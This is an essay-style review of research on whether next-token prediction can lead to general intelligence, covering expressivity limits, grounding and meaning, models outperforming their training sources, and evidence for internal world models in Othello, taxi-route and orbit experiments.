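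A pure text predictor doesn't get these extra steps, because every token it predicts has to be the next one in somebody else's text. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) calls such models "real-time" and contrasts them with models that may also emit a silent symbol, which adds nothing to the text but gives the model another round of computation. The definition of log loss allows silent steps, so a developer could let a model think for a thousand tokens before each prediction. Ordinary pretraining doesn't include such steps, and the text contains no examples of what to think during them.

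Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even linear predictors can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, provided their training data contains the right intermediate steps. Linear predictors can do little more than add up weighted inputs and pick the highest score.

No linear predictor can tell in a single step whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, even if the row has only two digits. But suppose each training example also gives the running answer after every digit (1 for odd, 0 for even) and notes whether the previous answer and the new digit were both 1. A linear rule can then predict each new symbol from the symbols just before it, and the last symbol is the final answer.

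Malach uses "length complexity" to mean the number of intermediate tokens a task needs. His theorem supports, in a sense, the idea that next-token prediction can learn anything, but it assumes training data that contains every step of the computation, in order, and somebody has to supply those steps. The same predictor would fail at the odd-or-even task if it had only questions and answers to learn from.

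In practice, trained models usually fall well short of what their architecture could theoretically compute in a single pass. Adding a long list of numbers is in TC⁰, so a transformer with the right parameters could do it without writing anything down. But without written reasoning, even the very large models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment could add only a few numbers at once. The gap may be narrowing, since *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. That would make sense if predicting text rewards a network for doing some of the missing work internally.

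### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

The theorems about factoring and satisfiability concern what a trained model can compute. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that no feasible training method can learn human-like behaviour from data, whatever the design of the network.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution of situations paired with human behaviour. The engineer has to find a program, within a given size limit, that behaves as a person might. The program only has to beat chance by a non-negligible margin, which is a very low standard. They prove that a feasible method for this task would also solve a learning problem known to be intractable under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP. They conclude that any AI systems built in the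 near future will be at best "decoys" of human cognition.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviour. The proof shows that no method succeeds on every distribution the engineer might face, but human behaviour has a particular distribution, which could be one of the easy ones. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. The repaired proof would also have to account for each learning method favouring some patterns over others, which may be why it succeeds on the data people produce.

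Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof's standard for success is low, and GPT-3 learned from examples to predict writing, which is human behaviour, far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is a small part of behaviour, or that predicting it isn't the same as having human cognition. Both points may be right, but neither follows from the theorem, which would make a shallow imitation just as hard to learn.

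### Does worst-case hardness matter for real text?

Lin and colleagues' proof is sound, but their results have a similar limitation. They show that *some* easily checked texts defeat every compact predictor, and they say they don't know whether most do. A problem can be hard in general and still be solved in practice, as universities do with exam timetabling every term. Like other results about polynomial time, theirs describe only what happens as texts grow, so they don't establish the length at which prediction stops being feasible.

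The factoring example is stronger because factoring is hard for typical numbers, not only for the worst ones. The internet does contain lists of cryptographic keys and leaked passwords next to their scrambled versions, and a perfect predictor would have to break the codes. But such texts are rare and hardly affect the average loss. If one line in every billion tokens added 1,000 bits to a predictor's total loss, its average loss would rise by a millionth of a bit per token, about 300 times less than the increase from never solving the murder in the earlier example of rare hard tokens.

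We can set these failures aside because people fail in the same places, and human-level general intelligence doesn't include breaking codes. That is a better reason than their small effect on the average, since a failure can do harm even when it barely changes the average, as the murder example showed. Where a person can work out the next word, a physical process in their brain has done the computation, so it can't be infeasible for every machine. Hardness theorems therefore can't rule out a machine that matches people on the predictions that need thought. At most, they limit how much better than people a machine could get.

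However, the machine may need as much time as the person does, so the limits on a single pass matter for ordinary text. Much writing has a milder form of the asymmetry in the factoring example. Crossword setters start from the answers, crime novelists know who the murderer is, and teachers often choose a tidy solution before they write the equation. Solving their problems might take a hundred times as much work as setting them, rather than 10²⁹⁶ times. That is too much work for one step of prediction, but a machine could easily do it in a few pages of reasoning.

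Perfect prediction is therefore sufficient for general intelligence, at least on tasks that people can pose as text, but it is almost certainly unattainable. An argument about real machines must assume a predictor that gets some tokens wrong, then show that it still correctly predicts the tokens a person could have worked out, given the same time to think.

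## Does written text contain enough to learn from, and does it set a ceiling?

People predict the next word using what they know about the world, much of which they learned by seeing and handling things. A text predictor has only text to learn from. Some critics conclude that no amount of text can teach a model what words mean. Others accept that a model could learn what people know, but doubt that it could learn more, because people wrote everything it learns from.

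### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) use a story to make their case about meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

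The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B used to praise messages like this one, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A suspects nothing. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and the octopus has no idea what to say.

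The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of language, such as marks on a page, and something outside language that the speaker wants to communicate.
2. A model that learns only from text observes only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation.

Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, and that people talking to it would eventually notice. People keep finding new things to talk about, so a model without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies to go undetected.

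This last claim is the important one if general intelligence is the ability to do tasks. An octopus that answered every message as well as B could do all of B's keyboard work, whether or not its words meant anything. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice, but that isn't a clean test of the claim, because developers train them on more than text prediction, and their training text contains far more about bears than A and B ever wrote. Bender and Koller said, however, that the amount of text made no difference. They also assumed that a system that doesn't learn meaning can only memorise, but a model that has learned a procedure for addition can answer sums that weren't in its training data.

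Premise 3 is easier to examine with programming languages. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but never seen any program's inputs or outputs. They argue that it could not know what a program does when it runs. Colleagues objected that public code is full of unit tests, short checks that, for example, a function returns 5 when given 2 and 3. Bender and Koller agree that these contain some information about meaning, but they think a learner could use it only if its developers had equipped it to recognise tests.

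### When meaning provably can't be recovered

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from such checks. The learner may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. After finitely many questions, it must write down a representation of each expression. It succeeds if another program can tell from two representations whether the expressions are equal in any given context, without asking further questions.

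If each expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents the expression by the first string equal to it. In arithmetic, "2+2", "1+3" and "4" could all be represented by "4". The learner can then tell that these expressions are equal without learning what number they refer to.

The method can fail when an expression's value depends on context. Suppose each program picks a number n and prints whether n is less than M, where M is a fixed value, possibly infinite, that the programs never state. A learner that has checked every n up to 1,000 and got "True" each time can't tell whether M is infinite, which would make the answer always "True", or 1,001. Whichever it assumes, it could be wrong about n = 1,001, and checking more values only moves the problem to larger numbers. Merrill and colleagues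 prove that no learner can succeed on every language of this kind.

This result has weaker implications for language models than it seems to. A learner that could run the programs would see the same answers, so no finite number of runs would be enough for it either. The difficulty is the ordinary one of generalising from a finite number of cases, and grounding the symbols in real outputs wouldn't remove it. It disappears if the numbers have a limit. With n up to a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each one can halve the range in which M might lie. The theorem also counts a single wrong answer as failure, while an error about a number that nobody writes hardly affects a model's log loss.

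Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved nothing about natural languages. They expect those to be harder, partly because a word like "that" can depend on what the speakers are looking at. Their learner also chooses its own questions and never gets a false answer, which is a big advantage over a language model that has to learn from whatever people wrote, including their mistakes.

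### Can words stand in for experience?

Mahoney argues that words can teach whatever a verbal test can examine. For example, a blind person can say that the sky is blue because somebody has told them. Some knowledge requires experience, such as how to swim or recognise a face, but he doubts that anyone could test it in words.

However, people haven't written down everything they could. For example, anyone who has folded laundry can picture a shirt being folded in half lengthways, turned over and rotated a quarter turn clockwise, and work out which way the sleeves point. That exact question may never have appeared in print, and a text predictor would have to derive the answer from descriptions of other shirts and folds. Mahoney himself considered it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone.

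Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject premise 1 instead. They point out that "justice" has a meaning but no object to point at, and that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even for ordinary objects, appearance may not matter much. Postage stamps made of clear glass, or larger than a house, would still be stamps if people paid for them and attached them to letters to get them delivered. According to this view, conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" is mostly its relations to "pay", "letter" and "deliver", and a model can learn such relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill allow that reference is part of the meaning of some words. In their view, the octopus understands "coconut" incompletely, much as people understood "water" before they knew its chemical composition.

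*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to resist the argument, Mandelkern and Linzen's proposal that models inherit reference from the people whose words they learn. In the same way, most of us can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because other people used the name before us. The survey paper also reports that in 2022 about half of researchers in language processing thought a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

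The philosophical dispute doesn't settle how much of the world a model can recover from text. Piantadosi and Hill think it could be a great deal, because human concepts shaped the text and might be inferred from it, as astronomers infer gravity from the moon's movements. They also mention a result showing that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a physical system with several. This makes their view plausible, but the result holds only in some cases, and nobody has proved a similar theorem for English.

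Colour is a good test case because sighted people learn it by seeing. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, studied three text-only models, including Google's BERT. Such models represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. The researchers compared the vectors for colour words with a standard map of colours, where the distance between two points shows how different the colours look to people.

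One comparison used 18 common colour words and checked whether pairs that look alike also have similar vectors. The rank correlation was at most 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order throughout. This is modest but more than chance would explain. The other comparison used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named, and fitted a linear formula to predict each sample's place on the map from the vectors. At best, the formula explained roughly 75 percentage points more of the variation than the same procedure with the colours shuffled. Just counting which words appear near each colour word gave 70 to 72 points.

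The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Abdou and colleagues represented each sample by averaging the vectors of the names people gave it. If 40 people called a sample "blue" and 11 called it "green", the average already places it between the two, using information from people who saw the sample. Even meaningless vectors might do quite well, which could be why simple counts came so close. The smaller figure of 0.33 is therefore better evidence that text alone conveys something about how colours look.

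Neither result shows that a model could pick out a red object. But Piantadosi and Hill report that Patel and Pavlick found that language models need only a few examples to match their concepts to real ones. If so, the octopus, once brought ashore and shown a coconut and a few other objects, should be able to work out what many others are.

### What a child sees

LeCun thinks text provides too little data, however much one can infer from it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he estimated that a large language model learns from about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly 20 megabytes per second, the child's optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, 50 times as much data as the model receives.

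Bytes are a poor measure here, because most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as what reached it a moment earlier. Children born blind grow up intelligent without this visual data, although they learn about the same world through touch, sound and movement. Comparing language alone is more informative. A four-year-old has heard a tiny fraction of the words that a model reads, so other experience or innate abilities must make up the difference.

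Developers now also train leading models on images, and some on video, so premise 2 no longer describes them. Bender and Koller said that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text and data about the world together. But the two have to be connected. In another of their thought experiments, a model gets English text and a huge collection of photographs without captions, and they argue that it still couldn't count the jumping dogs in a picture. Captions and narrated videos supply the connection. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which models trained on more than text matched human judgements better than text-only models did. They add that such models still can't simulate how their own actions would change their surroundings, a skill that watching video doesn't teach directly.

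Training on pictures makes the octopus argument less relevant to current systems, but it doesn't support the claim that text prediction is enough. If a system needs pictures to become generally intelligent, text prediction alone isn't enough. But a model can benefit from pictures without needing them, since more text might have taught it the same things.

### Can a predictor know more than its authors?

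Even if text teaches a model everything its writers knew, the model might learn nothing more, because its training rewards it for matching them. Such a model could still have human-level general intelligence, but if it only reproduced what people had written, it might be no use on a problem that nobody had solved.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that predicting an author can take more intelligence than being one, even when the text doesn't require factoring. A scientist can run an experiment and write down the result, but a predictor has to say what the result will be. Predicting the letters in someone's made-up nonsense words would require knowing that person extremely well, even though the person can type anything. To predict when a student will go wrong, it helps to know both the right answer and how the student thinks. A model that can do this can also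 write as the student would, and the errors it makes in that role won't show the limit of its own ability.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors see a new disease they don't understand. They write down that their patients mention farming bats, arrive with a cough and later run a fever. A model predicting these notes can begin by guessing "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving, it eventually has to learn how the disease develops, which none of the doctors knows.

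The example shows that log loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the people who wrote the text, but not that a model will improve that far. Log loss would also reward a model for predicting next week's lottery numbers, which no model can learn to do. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic sees no reason to think that a network of realistic size, trained on existing text, could get anywhere near perfect prediction. This criticism doesn't refute Yudkowsky's post, which makes a narrower point. He was answering people who said that learning from human text *can't* make a model smarter than the writers of that text.

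### Inferable answers and likely ones

A better objection to Yudkowsky applies even if the model has unlimited ability. Training on log loss pushes the model toward the probabilities of text that people have written, and that text includes no superhuman work. Suppose a perfect predictor could work out a cure for motor neurone disease from the medical literature, and someone gives it the opening "The cure for motor neurone disease is". On today's internet, the next words are probably "still unknown", an appeal for donations or an advertisement for a quack remedy, so the predictor correctly gives those high probabilities. Changing the opening to "From a medical textbook published in 2060" doesn't help much, because nearly all text that begins that way today is fiction. Further training on questions and answers changes which text the model predicts, but it still predicts the answers that the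 people who wrote the examples would give.

An answer that one could infer from the data isn't necessarily a likely continuation of it. The pseudonymous writer Janus, quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, sets the limit of what a model can learn at "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", where "their" refers to all the examples in the data. Even if Janus is right, this limit applies to what a model might learn, and getting the model to output what it has learned is a separate problem.

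How serious this problem is depends on the kind of text. In the doctors' notes, the next words record what happened to the patient, so the best prediction of the text is also the best forecast for the patient, and it can be better than any doctor's. The text after the opening about a cure records what people believe, so a better predictor reproduces those beliefs more accurately, including the false ones.

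The opening can sometimes select for quality. Suppose a collection of chess games gives the winner's name before the moves. If the opening says that White wins, the probability of each of White's moves becomes:

P(move | White wins) ∝ P(move) × P(White wins | move)

Suppose that in some position White chooses move A 70% of the time and wins 40% of those games, and chooses move B 30% of the time and wins 80%. Naming White as the winner raises the probability of B from 30% to 46%, but A is still more likely because players choose it so much more often. This method only works because the records include games that White won. It has no such examples to draw on for a problem like motor neurone disease, because no existing medical paper contains a cure.

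Even inference from text has limits, because several explanations can fit the same text. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and 30% of those who take it die, compared with 10% of the rest. A predictor should expect more deaths among patients who took the drug. It can do so without knowing whether the drug kills people or saves them, and the patients' medical notes may not contain enough information to tell. A researcher can find out by giving the drug to patients at random. A model can read about past trials, but if nobody has run the right one, more training on existing text won't settle the question.

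### Models that beat their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found direct evidence that a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, they trained small transformers to predict the text of chess games from the website Lichess. The text contained only moves and results, with no board, rules or ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to several strengths.

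The models trained on chess players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at a very low temperature. Temperature controls how a model chooses among its predicted moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves at random according to the probabilities it assigns them, and close to 0 it almost always picks the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have made each move, a model at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best player, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores.

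To see why the most likely move can be better, suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each with probability 10%. A model that picks moves with these probabilities also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely move finds it every time. This works like a majority vote, and it depends on the players making different mistakes, because the model will repeat any mistake that most of them make.

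In common positions, the games in the third model's training data varied less than those of weaker players, which may explain why the model never rose significantly above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. Players at that level may share misunderstandings. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%, and large improvements in a few positions accounted for much of the gain.

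The model plays better here by departing from its own predictions. A program that assigned all its probability to one move would predict people very badly, like the machine that always answers "Canberra". The ability comes from text prediction, but the user has to ask for the most likely move instead of a typical one. Zhang and colleagues also stress that they found a way to remove errors, but no evidence of solutions that human experts couldn't have found.

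In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model could outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained language models on the text. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model that gave its most likely answer got over 80% right. Choosing the most likely answer was no longer reliable when experts shared misconceptions. A model could still be almost perfect if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

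The hardest test required combining facts known to different experts. One expert might know which country a person was born in and another that country's official language, but neither could name the official language of the person's birth country. A model trained on both experts' knowledge got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Rephrasing the individual facts during training raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%. Written reasoning helps because each step is a fact that one of the experts knew.

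Much research consists of connecting facts that different people already know, so this ability could take a model well beyond any one author. But the experiment gave the model examples of how to connect such facts, and it only had to apply the pattern to new ones. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would find a method that none of its sources had used. Training by reward might lead to skill discovery, because it can reinforce a method that works even if nobody has written it down.

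## Do trained predictors model the world or rely on shortcuts?

Even if text contains enough information to learn how the world works, a model might lower its loss without learning it. The argument from prediction to general intelligence assumes that predicting text well requires representing whatever produced it, such as a murderer's plan or the course of a disease. Two philosophers have described machines that produce all the right words without representing any of this.

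### Block's table and Searle's room

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It behaves like an intelligent person, but the programmers did all the thinking, and Block judged the machine no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

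Nobody could build this machine, because its table would be too large. If the judge types only 500 characters, about 90 words, and English has an entropy of 1 bit per character, the judge could type roughly 2⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, ordinary messages. The table needs an entry for each. At Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits, it still needs 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-3 has fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters. A real model that copes with such conversations must therefore work out most of its replies from something far more compact than a list of them.

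Block knew that the table was physically impossible, and its size doesn't affect his point about what intelligence is. The calculation rules out a complete table in any real machine, but it doesn't show what a model uses instead. A model could rely on stock phrases and many thousands of rules of thumb, which need much less storage than the table and could still fail on anything unusual.

John Searle argued in 1980, with his Chinese room thought experiment, that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to copy out characters as answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the man doesn't understand a word. A common reply is that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered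 that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

Searle assumes that the room gives good answers, so his argument can't show that a symbol-manipulating machine would fail at any task. If general intelligence is an ability, the room has it, at least for written tasks. The argument does bear on Williamson's claim that a good predictor must have "some sort of understanding", and on Agüera y Arcas's claim that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. In his book for Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas compares intelligence to an artificial kidney. A patient who needs one cares whether it does a kidney's job, not what it is made of. He thinks the question stops being scientific if we say that something can pass every test for intelligence and still not really be intelligent.

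But nobody can run every test. A surgeon who had watched the artificial kidney work for a week would still want to know how it worked, because that would help predict whether it would last for years. Similarly, a model's inner workings are evidence of how it will handle problems it hasn't been tested on, and general intelligence has to include the ability to handle new problems.

### A board inside the network

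In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a model of the world inside a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves. Each move was a single token, one for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The lists didn't describe the board or show which squares were next to each other.

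After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To test whether the network represented the board, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The low error rate therefore depended on what the network had learned in training, not just on the probes' own computation.

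A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's internal activity until the probe's output gave a different colour for one square, and checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach. That would be hard to explain if the network had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

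Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same board, in which the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This suits the task because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. With these labels, a probe that only computes weighted sums correctly classified 99.6% of squares, and adding a fixed vector to the activity at each layer changed a disc's recorded owner. But in the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves.

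Othello-GPT also seems to work out the board using many local shortcuts. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network then correct it. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for such neurons automatically. Together, the shortcuts seem to produce an accurate board, so finding shortcuts in a network doesn't show that it has no model of the world.

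Whether a trained predictor has a world model depends on the definition. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), interpretability researchers have largely settled on a modest one, in which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever generated the data. Othello-GPT meets this definition. Reinforcement learning uses a stricter one, which requires a model that explicitly simulates how the world will change.

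### Intermediate steps and plans

Othello is a much smaller world than the one people write about, but researchers have found similar evidence in language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". To reach its original answer, the model had combined two facts within a single prediction, without writing down the first.

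The researchers also asked Claude for rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated "rabbit" before writing the second line, which ended with that word. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had chosen a word to end on and then written a line leading to it, although its pretraining rewarded only predicting the next token. The researchers selected these examples, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude had also gone through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the planning came from text prediction alone.

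Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes another Anthropic study, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line already has and how many will fit. It represents these counts as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating one curve against another. This method is odd, but it is a real calculation rather than a lookup of which tokens often come before a line break.

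The essay argues that prediction describes how training shaped the network, not what the network does internally. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring people who had more surviving children, but somebody doing algebra isn't thinking about children. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training goal alone that a model can only have learned shallow statistics. But it doesn't show which methods a given model learned, and training can just as well produce bad ones.

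### The streets of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. They proved that a predictor recovers such a world completely if, in every situation, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens. Perfect prediction of this kind therefore requires a correct world model, or something that behaves just like one.

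Almost perfect prediction doesn't prove that a predictor models the world. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. The only rule is that nobody may use a full column. A program that picks a column at random doesn't track the board, but in over 99% of possible positions no column is full, so any move it makes is legal.

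They then trained three transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

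The models did much worse on a test comparing two partial routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. Any legal continuation of one should also be legal for the other. The random-walk model passed in only half of the cases, and the other two models in a tenth or less. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's directions, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Random errors at the same rate would have left the map much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

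In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They could also "teleport" the taxi by replacing the representation of its position with that of another intersection next to the destination. Across 200 such edits, the model chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers inserted random intersections. Another representation worked like a compass pointing to the destination. When they fixed it at north, the taxi went north, and when they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

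The model had an internal map but sometimes got the taxi's position on it wrong. It represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger, and the model picks a turn that exists there but not where the taxi is. In the comparison of two routes, Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs and found that the model had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors occurred later, when the model continued the routes.

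This is a strong reply to the claim that the random-walk model had no coherent map, but the model still often fails when forced to take detours. Strengthening the correct position signal after each move raised the share of test rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. It raised success on rides with frequent forced detours only from 63% to 72%. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the two models trained on shortest routes had far poorer maps, so the original conclusion still holds for them.

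### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts planets' positions has discovered gravity. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn this.

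The model learned poorly. When researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and left out distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

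The test was harder than it sounds because the force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet follows the same orbit around a heavy sun whatever its mass. Even a perfect predictor of orbits therefore doesn't need to represent the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues tried to allow for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were no better. In a smaller experiment, they gave ten known values to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in mid-2025, and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, though the models weren't told that the numbers were forces.

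*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. It only partly learned this, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance.

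Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. What the models learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions visible | How well probes recovered the force (R²) | How well probes recovered the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

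An R² of 1 is a perfect match. With two positions, a model has to calculate the planet's acceleration, as Newton did. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, as Kepler did. The second method predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise.

So the model with the lower prediction error had learned less about force. Vafa and colleagues ignored the planets' pull on each other and calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so a network that fits ellipses does represent what produced its data. Its predictions would be wrong for three bodies of similar mass orbiting each other, because they don't follow ellipses. Newton's law would still apply, but nothing in the training data favoured it over ellipses.

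### Likely answers and unlikely ones

McCoy and colleagues looked for signs of shortcuts in full-sized language models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that a model trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

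| Task | Accuracy in the more common case | Accuracy in the rarer case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely words) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely words) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (usual version) | 23% (rare version) |

In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence by moving every letter back 13 places in the alphabet. It correctly answered, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 incorrectly answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet, but a general method for shifting letters would work equally well for both.

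Bayes' rule explains why a predictor makes this sort of mistake:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(answer) × P(cipher | answer)

Suppose a model's rough reading of the letters favours the right sentence over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common. The right sentence then gets only 2% of the probability shared between the two. If the model could read the cipher exactly, the ordinary sentence would get zero probability, however common it was. A perfect predictor would therefore not favour common sentences over correct ones on these tasks. GPT-4 was making up for poor deciphering with good knowledge of English, which usually helps on ordinary text.

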